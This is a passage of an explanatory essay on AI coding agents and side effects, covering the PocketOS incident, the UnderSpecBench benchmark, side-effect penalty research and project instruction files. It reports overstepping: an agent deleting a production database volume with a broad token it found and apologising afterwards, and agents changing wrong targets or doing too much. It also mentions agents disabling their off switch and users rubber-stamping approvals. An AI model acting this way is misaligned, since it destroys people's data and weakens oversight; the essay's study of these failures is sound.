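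By Monday, Crane had announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive said in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps extra backups at another site in case of disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The data was therefore recoverable all along, but nobody at PocketOS knew that. Most of the harm came from the delay in finding out, because Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes and more than 30 hours later still had no answer about whether recovery was possible.

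### What the agent was asked, allowed and able to do

Crane described the request only as a routine task in staging, without quoting it. The request evidently left open what to do about mismatched login details. The agent could have reported the problem, asked for the right details or looked for a fix that deleted nothing. Crane and Railway agree that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a standing rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't explicitly requested. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover a storage volume, although its purpose clearly did. The agent also quoted what seems to have been another rule, in capitals, against guessing, and that rule did apply.

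The agent was *able* to do much more. Abdelwahab says the token gave access to everything in the account, the widest level Railway offered. Railway also had narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but its process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to pick. *Gone in 9 seconds*, a news report from the Australian Computer Society, describes critics who thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." But an agent that can read a file can use any key stored in it, whatever the owner intended. With a token limited to web addresses, the same decision would have produced an error message and no damage.

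The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, it made a factual mistake about the volume. Deleting a block of storage was also an extreme response to a login problem, even if the storage had held only test data. This choice of method, rather than the factual mistake, resembles a heuristic mismatch, though it also broke a requirement that almost any reader would have inferred.

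The agent's explanation is weak evidence of its reasons. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such explanations from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. An angry customer who asks for an explanation may just get an apology. There is stronger evidence for the deletion, because Crane and Railway published the same command.

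### What an undo is worth

Until that week, a Railway volume deleted through the company's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while one deleted through the API was lost at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) cites the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

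An invented example shows how much such a delay can matter. Suppose an agent can either find the correct login details or delete a volume and create a new one. Deleting saves $15 of somebody's time, but the volume has a 2% chance of holding live data. If it does, restoring the data costs $500 in disruption, and losing it for good costs $200,000.

| Can anyone undo the deletion? | Expected cost of deleting |
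|---|---|
| Yes, always | 2% × $500 = $10 |
| Yes, but there is a 10% chance that nobody notices in time | 2% × (90% × $500 + 10% × $200,000) = $409 |
| No | 2% × $200,000 = $4,000 |

An agent that always prefers the quicker method gains $5 in the first row and loses almost $4,000 in the last, though its priorities are the same in both. The middle row applies to damage that goes unnoticed for a while, such as the loss of old records that nobody opens until the end of the year.

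An action's scope matters for a similar reason. The more things an action affects, the more likely it is that somebody needs one of them. Sorting a list in place, for example, became riskier when fifty other pieces of code used the list. Each mistake may also harm more people. Formal penalties for side effects are meant to make an agent take such harm into account, but a 48-hour delay helps even when the agent ignores the harm.

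### One job in 32 wordings

A similar incident followed the one at PocketOS. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. News reports can't show how often agents' deletions cause damage, because journalists rarely cover the ones that go well.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduced UnderSpecBench in July 2026, a benchmark that measures how agents behave when given vague instructions for this kind of work. Its 69 groups of tasks cover routine software operations, such as deleting an old version of some code, restarting a service or silencing an alarm. The researchers based each group on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. One such incident was the accidental deletion of a production database at GitLab, a code-hosting company, in 2017.

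For each group, they wrote one fully explicit instruction and then produced 31 variants by substituting phrases. The variants differ in three ways:

| What varied | Levels | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of intent | 4 | States the action in full | Removes context and adds hints that the system is live |
| Certainty of target | 4 | Names one particular object | Uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects |
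| Reach of the consequences | 2 | Describes a contained system | Describes a shared or live system, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it |

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings for each group, and 2,208 in total. Only the wording changes, while the files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any difference in an agent's behavior must come from the wording or from chance.

A program compares the state of the system before and after each run. It checks whether the agent performed the intended action, whether it changed any object other than the intended one (a *wrong target*), and whether it did more than the task required (*excessive scope*). A run is a *safe success* if the agent performed the intended action with no wrong target or excessive scope.

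Suppose an agent is told to delete one old branch (a separate line of work on some code). If it deletes only that branch, the run is a safe success. If it deletes a colleague's branch, it has hit a wrong target, and if it deletes the right branch with a command that also overrides the branch's protection, the scope is excessive. A run can have both faults, for example if the agent deletes every branch that looks old.

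The researchers tested three models in three harnesses, in five combinations. They let the agents act without asking for approval.

| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs in which it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
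| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives these figures as a share of all runs, but that share is 27.0% to 46.3%. The difference matters most for DeepSeek-v4, which crossed boundaries in far more runs than any other combination but also had the most safe successes, at 36.8% of runs. It acted more often than Haiku in Claude Code, but was no more likely to cross a boundary when it did.

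### The wrong object, or too much force?

An agent that uses unnecessary force to delete the right branch has understood the request but chosen a method the person probably wouldn't have picked. This is a heuristic mismatch in the strict sense, whereas deleting the wrong branch comes from misunderstanding which branch the person meant.

The published totals don't separate the two faults, because a run with both counts towards both totals. But every run in which an agent acted was either a safe success or crossed a boundary, so subtracting the percentages for safe successes and wrong targets from 100% leaves the runs in which the agent changed only the right object but did too much.

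| Result when the agent acted | Exact target named | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Changed only the right object, but did too much | 22.5% | 16.3% |

As the target became vaguer, safe successes almost disappeared, and the increase in wrong targets accounts for the whole drop. According to the researchers, the agents picked a plausible-looking object and acted on it without checking. This can happen without any difference in priorities, since the person and the agent may agree completely about how to delete a branch and still have different branches in mind.

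The 22.5% is better evidence of heuristic mismatch, because in that share of the runs in which they acted, agents knew exactly which object to change but did more to it than necessary. Naming the target, which the researchers consider the easiest step a user can take, would not have prevented this. The true share could be higher, since runs in which too broad a command also hit other objects are counted in the row for wrong objects. It could also be lower, because the researchers admit that the minimal scope is debatable for a few tasks.

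Vague intent did less harm than a vague target. From the clearest statement of intent to the vaguest, safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which the agent acted. An agent that knows which object the person means can often work out what to do with it.

### Warnings in the wording, and systems that many people share

People usually become more careful when they hear that a mistake would be permanent, but the agents hardly did. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Of the runs in which they acted, 42.4% and 43.0% respectively were safe successes.

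Two features of the design weaken this striking result. The environment never changed, so an agent that inspected the system before acting would have found the same files whatever the instruction had warned about. The wordings with vaguer intent also included hints that the system was live, and agents given those wordings acted in 58.5% of runs, compared with 72.3% for the clearest wordings. Some of that drop could be a response to danger, but the benchmark can't measure how much, because the same wordings also removed information about what the person wanted.

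The system that an agent was changing affected the rate of excessive scope much more than any warning did. The researchers sorted the tasks into nine areas. In seven of them, the agent mostly had to change a single object, such as a branch, a file or an entry in a list, and excessive scope occurred in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. In the other two, the agent worked on systems that many services share. Excessive scope occurred in 59.8% of runs that involved releasing software and directing traffic to it, and in 77.2% of runs that involved infrastructure, which includes limits on processor use, alarms and log files.

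The researchers attribute this to the structure of shared systems, where, on their account, an agent with the same habits does more damage. To silence one alarm, for example, an agent may have to write a rule that the whole alarm system follows, and a rule that is slightly too broad will silence other alarms too. Deleting one file gives the agent fewer chances to go too far.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Each group of tasks belongs to only one area, so the tasks on shared systems might also have been harder, or graded against a stricter idea of minimal scope. Part of the difference also arises because the percentages cover all runs, including those where the agent didn't act, and agents acted more often on shared systems. On infrastructure, safe successes (12.6%) and excessive scope (77.2%) add up to about 90% of runs, so agents acted in at least that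 many, compared with about 65% overall.

### When the agents asked

Agents that didn't act rarely refused, and refusals made up at most 2.5% of runs for any combination. Some asked a question instead, and others stopped after producing a plan or a report.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer. The researchers think this is because a missing target is easy to ask about. For example, an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the person means. Vague intent had a less regular effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked questions in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest, where it may have been unclear what to ask.

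Dangerous consequences prompted few extra questions. The same combination asked in 42.0% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 47.1% when it described a shared or live one. The researchers call this flat, though it may be a small increase. A warning doesn't mean that information is missing, so an agent that asks only about missing information has nothing to ask. An agent could still ask for confirmation, as many programs do before they delete a file.

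The harness also affected how often Codex-5.1-mini asked questions. It asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. The researchers suspect that Codex's dedicated tool for asking makes it easier, but they didn't test this. They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool.

Their own results are a reason for caution about that advice. The model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but it crossed a boundary in about the same share of runs (32.6% against 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes (15.5% against 25.3%). So the extra questions didn't reduce the damage, and the model may have asked mostly in cases it would otherwise have handled safely.

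### How far the figures apply

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of instructions, so the differences between wordings are more informative. Only a quarter of the wordings in the benchmark named an exact target, and real requests may be clearer or vaguer. If four out of five requests named the target exactly and the rest were as vague as the vaguest in the benchmark, agents would cross a boundary in about 42% of the runs in which they acted.

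Two of the three models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, cheap versions, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may guess less. But the agent at PocketOS ran on a flagship model, so a lack of ability can't fully explain such incidents.

The agents worked in sealed test environments with real versions of simple tools such as git, but simulations of services that were too large to install. Many of the simulated services run live systems, the area with the worst results, so flaws in the simulations could have contributed to those results. The figure for infrastructure is also based on few tasks. The paper lists seven groups in that area, but only three in its discussion of limitations.

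The benchmark accepts only one action as correct for each task. A competent programmer might have solved some of the tasks in another harmless way, which the scoring program would have marked as a fault. The published results also include a column for the share of runs in which the agent neither completed the task nor crossed a boundary. Adding that share to the shares of safe successes and boundary crossings gives more than 100% for every combination, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The rates used here are consistent with one another.

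UnderSpecBench also differs from the PocketOS case in that its instructions always call for some change, and the agent has to work out which one and how far to go. At PocketOS, nobody had asked for anything like a deletion. The agent chose it to get around an obstacle, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents do that.

Finally, the researchers switched off the step where a person approves each action. With approval on, someone could have stopped some of the mistakes. But *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, and a person who has just approved dozens of them may not read the next one closely enough to notice that it deletes the wrong volume.

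## Can a general rule against side effects settle the choice?

If people approve almost everything a coding agent asks to do, a standing rule such as "change nothing that the task doesn't require" might protect them better than more requests for approval. An agent that followed this rule would not have renamed the photo files or deleted the volume at PocketOS, even if nobody had thought to forbid either action in advance. Researchers turned this idea into formulas years before language models could work as agents, and more recent studies have tried it as a written instruction.

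### What happens to whatever the request leaves out

A person who says nothing about file names probably expects them to stay as they are. But a system that scores results only by what the request mentions gives the names no value, so it will change them for any gain in something it does score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a system's score leaves out things people value.

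In the model, the world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each. The person assigns a value U(s) to each state of the world s. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI system receives a *proxy*, an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and keeps raising its score on the proxy for as long as it can.

Their main theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of value u, the states that are possible and worth at least u to the person must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, improving the proxy eventually brings the person's value down to u or below, however low u is.

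The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged but frees some resources, which the system can use to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A system that keeps improving the proxy will eventually reach scores that high.

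Suppose a programmer cares about a program's speed, x, and how easy it is to maintain, y. Zero is normal for both, and limited working time means that x + y can't exceed 0. In this invented example, the value to the programmer is

U = 10 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

so each further loss hurts more than the one before. The program starts out slow, and the request mentions only speed.

| Speed (x) | Ease of maintenance (y) | Value to the programmer (U) |
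|---|---|---|
| −2 (start) | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 5.75 |
| 4 | −4 | −6.06 |
| 6 | −6 | −54.02 |

At first the system uses spare time, and the programmer benefits. After that, every gain in speed makes the program harder to maintain. When y reaches −10, U is about −1,014. If y could never fall below −2, the process would stop at 5.75, better than the start. The loss also disappears if the programmer's value is simply x + y, because each unit of speed makes up for the unit of maintainability it replaces.

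Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) point out in *Expectation Alignment* that people leave expectations out of a task specification because listing them all is inefficient, and because they ignore outcomes they wrongly believe to be impossible. For example, few people would think to forbid an agent from deleting a database with a token meant for web addresses.

### Why language models do better than the theorem predicts

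Two of the model's assumptions fit today's agents poorly. A language model learns many of people's unstated priorities from its training data, and a coding agent stops when it judges the task done instead of looking for ever smaller gains.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how stating an agent's permissions affects whether it oversteps them. They gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained two rubbish files, two project files and the only copy of a live system's login details. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether they included a block stating what the agent was permitted to do. In a paired comparison, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of cases without the block and in none with it.

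So leaving limits out of the request led to overstepping in 17.1% of cases, but the agent kept within those limits in the other 82.9%. A system indifferent to everything unmentioned would have done that only by luck. The 17.1% doesn't show how often agents overstep on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless script set off more traps than a cautious one. The harness also made a large difference. Across the whole benchmark, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three more permissive harnesses.

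### Putting a price on change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a repair that holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the person. In the example above, the system would stop in the second row, where U reaches its highest available value of 8.

The repair can also block a good trade. If the program had started at x = −2 and y = 2, there would have been no spare time, so the system couldn't have changed anything. U would have stayed at 5.75, although giving up two units of maintainability would have raised it to 8. A more basic problem is that the system needs to know what the unmentioned attributes are, and the request doesn't list them.

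Researchers therefore looked for a penalty that responds to change in general. It usually takes this form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A small grid shows how such penalties work.

| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
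| empty | empty | empty |

A robot moves one square at a time, not diagonally. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route takes two steps and earns 8, but breaks the vase. The detour through the bottom row takes four steps and earns 6. This world has 11 possible states, because the robot can be in any of the six squares once the vase is broken, but only in the five squares without the vase while it's intact.

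**Relative reachability.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over each state s. R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. It equals γᴺ if the shortest way takes N steps, where γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 1, R is simply 1 for states the agent can reach and 0 for the rest. The "max" means that newly reachable states don't count.

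While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 11 states, since it can still break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only six, so d = 5/11, or about 0.45. If β is 10 and the penalty applies once, at the step that breaks the vase, the direct route earns about 3.5 and the detour still earns 6. The detour earns more whenever β is above 4.4.

A simpler penalty would be the same for every irreversible step. Krakovna and colleagues rejected this because a robot that had to break one vase would then have no reason to spare a hundred others.

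**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still earn on goal i after that action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are three goals, each worth 1 however long it takes to reach: the bottom-left square with the vase intact, the bottom-right square, and the vase's square. Stepping onto the vase makes only the first goal impossible, so the penalty is 1, which lowers the robot's reward by λ/3. The robot takes the detour if λ is above 6.

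The goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough in their grids, because an action that ruins one plan tends to ruin many others. Their formula also penalizes gains in what the agent can achieve. This matters when an agent can disable its own off switch, because staying on lets it achieve more, and a penalty based only on losses would not include that gain.

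**Future tasks.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want to do something else afterwards. They add a reward for leaving later tasks possible:

extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ(s) is γᴺ if that task would take N steps from state s, and 0 if it has become impossible. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. Suppose each of the 11 states is equally likely to be the next goal, β is 10 and γ is very close to 1. At the end, an intact vase is then worth 10 and a broken one about 5.5, so the detour earns a total of 16 and the direct route 13.5. The owner of the photo book also had a future task that renaming the files made much harder.

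### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can make an otherwise sensible penalty harmful. If a colleague throws the vase away, the basic future-tasks reward falls by about 4.5, just as it would if the robot were responsible. A robot that can stop the colleague by taking two extra steps therefore has a net gain of about 2.5 from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

One test of the future-tasks reward, which encourages an agent to keep later tasks possible, used a model of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal without touching the dish. With the basic version of the reward, it took the dish off the belt in every episode, because an eaten dish rules out any later task that involves it. The interference stopped when the reward counted only future tasks that would still have been possible had the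 agent done nothing. If the agent did nothing, the customer would eat the sushi, so saving it earned no reward.

A coding agent could make the same mistake. If it takes "leave everything as you found it" literally, it might restore a file that a colleague deliberately deleted while the agent was working.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent prevents changes made by others | It takes the sushi away from the customer |
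| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work | It saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest step | The agent ignores harm that it has already set in motion | It opens a door to leave the house, and lets the wind knock over a vase |

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues favoured comparing each step with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed harm, they also predicted what would happen next in each case. The door example in the 2020 paper shows why this isn't enough. The agent has to open the door to leave, and it is penalised at that point because the vase is predicted to break. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with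 a world in which the agent never acted, although that baseline had led some agents in the 2018 experiments to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe comparison either. The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. A rule that compares outcomes with that crash wouldn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, stopping could be the most damaging choice for an agent halfway through moving a database.

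### From grids to working agents

These methods did well in the test environments their inventors built. The planning version of Turner and colleagues' agent passed all five of their tests. But relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only when there are few states. The exact version of the future-tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version still caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

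Nobody can list all the possible states of a company's servers, so work with language models has kept the idea of a penalty without most of the calculation. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), other evaluators score each proposed action, and the penalty grows as the action's scores move away from those of a cautious alternative.

Another approach labels each tool by the effects it can have. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, though these labels are advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office with such labels. They class sending an email as destructive because no one can undo it once the recipients have read it. They class moving a calendar event as an ordinary change because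 someone can move it back.

They then trained small models to ask for confirmation before any destructive call. The models learned to do so with the tools used in training, but did so much less often with the unfamiliar tools of an online shop. The models seemed to have linked the rule to particular tool names. Including the labels in the tool descriptions helped only a little.

A natural way to test the rule on code is to undo each change in turn and see whether anything fails. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, did this for 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot agent with 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests still passed without 11% of an agent's blocks of code on average, compared with about 14% for the developers' own fixes. The developers did better on a stricter check that also compared the programs' behaviour. So agents' fixes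 were not obviously more wasteful than people's, even though the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did.

On that benchmark, 61% of the additional material was tests and 13% was documentation. A strict rule against unrequested changes would discourage both, but METR's reviewers wanted more of them in the agent patches they examined.

Even with tests, it's hard to tell an unnecessary change from a necessary one. Goel and colleagues also tried deleting unneeded code automatically, using only tests the agent could see. This caught 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it deleted was needed, and 11% of the trimmed fixes no longer solved the problem. When the researchers asked agents to check their own changes, the agents found only 36% of the unneeded code, though they were right about two-thirds of what they flagged.

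### The rule as an instruction

An instruction in plain language is much easier to add than a penalty, and OpenAI already uses such instructions to guide its models on side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the effect of more specific instructions. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed the changes each request authorised. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. In a follow-up with three models and 115 of the harder tasks, the researchers added one of two rules to the instructions. The confirmation rule required the model to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. The preview rule required it to list all its intended changes before making any.

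| Model | Unauthorised changes: no rule | Preview | Confirmation | Task success: no rule | Preview | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 91.3% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 20.0% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 84.3% |

Confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, and task success fell by 13 to 17 points. That fall is an underestimate, because the benchmark counted every run as a success on 45 of the 115 tasks. The requests in those tasks were ambiguous and the right response was to ask a question, so there was no goal to check. On the other 70, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from about 93% to 66%, and the other two models lost 21 to 23 points. The benchmark ended the run when a model asked a question, but in a real office a user could have answered, so some of those failures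 would only have been delays.

People also disagree about which changes are side effects. In one task, a customer had complained by email, and the user asked the agent to reply. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to the support ticket about the same problem. The benchmark counts that as unauthorised, but some managers would welcome it. When three people judged a sample of 106 changes, they reached no clear majority on 28.

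A general rule also works only if the model notices when it applies. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built a game in which reading a record fixes the fact it contains, so an agent that reads the wrong one loses the chance to change that fact. Several models often made this mistake. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it at every record prevented most of them. The models could evidently work out which option they were about to lose, but often didn't unless prompted at that moment. This may partly explain why the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly changed their behaviour when an instruction described a shared or live system.

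### Who sets the price?

Every version of the rule needs a weight for the side-effect penalty, and the formulas don't supply one. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of this weight, β, and kept whichever scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. That is a fair way to test a penalty, but a user whose preferences were available in that form wouldn't need a penalty. In the 2020 paper, they chose the highest β that still let the agent finish its task, which puts finishing ahead of everything else. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. The penalty for that was the weight λ, which made the net reward for finishing 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above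 1.

The choice between copying a list and sorting it in place shows why no single penalty weight β will work. Sorting in place destroys the original sequence, which relative reachability counts as a loss. Copying uses memory that the program can release later, so it normally incurs no penalty. An agent following the rule will therefore copy the list if β is high enough.

Copying was the wrong choice on the small device, because its expected cost was $100, compared with $50 for sorting in place. If the rule puts a dollar price on overwriting the caller's list, and the agent overwrites the list whenever copying would cost more than that price, then the price has to be below $100 for the agent to choose correctly.

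But if three other pieces of code used the list instead of one, sorting in place would cost about $149, and the price would have to be above $100. The list, the device and the change are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the change can't get both right. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. That would help, but it would still require asking people for their priorities. An agent could search the code to see what else uses the list, but someone at the shop would still need to tell it how much a parcel sent to the wrong address costs.

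## Do written instructions bring the choices into line?

Someone at the shop could write down once how much a misdirected parcel costs, instead of explaining it in every request. The usual place is an *instruction file*, a text file in the project that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. The two most common are AGENTS.md, which several agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. Anything in the file counts as part of the specification, so it can narrow the set of valid solutions before anyone makes a request.

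### What goes into the file

The shop's file might look like this:

```
orders/ sorts orders and makes reports. labels/ prints address labels.
Do not add new libraries.
Prefer copies to in-place changes unless memory is short, because
other code may rely on a list's original sequence.
```

The line about folders describes how the code is organized. The ban on new libraries makes some solutions invalid. The sentence about copies shows the agent which version of `by_date` the shop prefers, though both remain valid.

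*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how this text reaches the model. Claude Code inserts it just before the user's request, with a note that these instructions override the model's default behaviour. Codex does much the same without the note. Both harnesses also include a personal file for instructions that apply to all of a user's projects. The project's code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file.

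Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular, active projects in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md file, a CLAUDE.md file or both, with a median of 818 words per project. On average, 53% of the statements in these files were rules and 30% were descriptions. The rules most often covered coding conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. Language models classified the statements, and their choice of subject matched a human check only 43% to 50% of the time, so the findings on subjects are rough.

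Some projects have opposite rules for agents, so no default could suit them all. Among files with rules about code review, 7.0% include an instruction to check style and 7.7% include an instruction not to nitpick.

### Why a reason helps

Zarzycki found that 74.0% of instructions come without a reason. The shop could also have left out the reason and written only "never call `sort()` on a list", but that rule would fit some cases badly.

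| What the agent might do | "Never call `sort()` on a list" | The priority with its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the caller's list in place | Forbids it | Discourages it |
| Reverse the caller's list in place | Doesn't cover it | Discourages it, because the sequence changes |
| Make a new list and sort that | Forbids it | Allows it, because no other code uses the new list |
| Sort in place when memory can't hold a copy | Forbids it | Allows it |

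Knowing the reason for an instruction also helps an agent apply its exception. On the small device, sorting in place was the better choice when one other piece of code used the list, but copying was better when three did. An agent following "unless memory is short" would sort in place both times. An agent that knows why the list's order matters can search for other code that uses the list.

But a reason covers only what its author had in mind. The one in the shop's file is about the sequence of a list, so it doesn't cover changes to a customer's delivery address, which a copied list shares with the original. "Callers expect their data to stay unchanged" would cover both. None of the experiments described below compared the same rules with and without reasons, so the case for adding reasons is still untested.

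### Do agents do better work with a file?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Each agent attempted each task without an instruction file, with one written by the project's developers, and with one generated by a language model. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Average running costs rose by about 19% with the developers' files and 23% with the generated ones.

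*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found instead that Codex finished faster and produced less output with these files. The researchers had it redo 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it, and median output was 17% shorter with the file. They inspected 50 tasks to rule out empty or random changes, but didn't test whether the code worked.

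Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that the results of these studies may differ because one used Codex and the other Claude, and a task that reveals a file's effect on one agent may be too easy or too hard for the other. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and its average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54 when it had the developers' files, although both averages are imprecise. The choice of projects and tasks could matter as much as the agent. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, in projects whose files described their conventions, structure and purpose.

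Khatri's own experiment used 17 tasks from three projects, though two of the tasks were run only with Codex. Claude Code passed the tests in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Khatri also inspected runs that narrowly failed and attributed the failures to mistakes in design or detail rather than to missing knowledge of the project.

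These results don't show whether instruction files reduce heuristic mismatches. Both versions of `by_date` pass the shop's test, so a file could always determine which version an agent chooses without changing the success rate. The tools agents used are better evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are also more likely to need it, but even within the same projects, agents used more project-specific tools with a file than without one.

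One of Khatri's projects had an instruction file with a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it. These averages come from only a handful of tasks, but the difference would matter to anyone waiting for the result.

Instruction files seem less useful for describing a project's layout, which an agent can find by listing the folders, than for stating the priorities of the people it works for, which it can't look up. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with an instruction file were no quicker to reach the files they needed to change than agents without one, even though most of the instruction files included an overview of the project.

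### Prohibitions and positive instructions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of rule help. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on problems from SWE-bench Verified that it had solved in one or two of three attempts. They gave it 18 general rules, then removed one at a time and measured the success rate on 35 problems.

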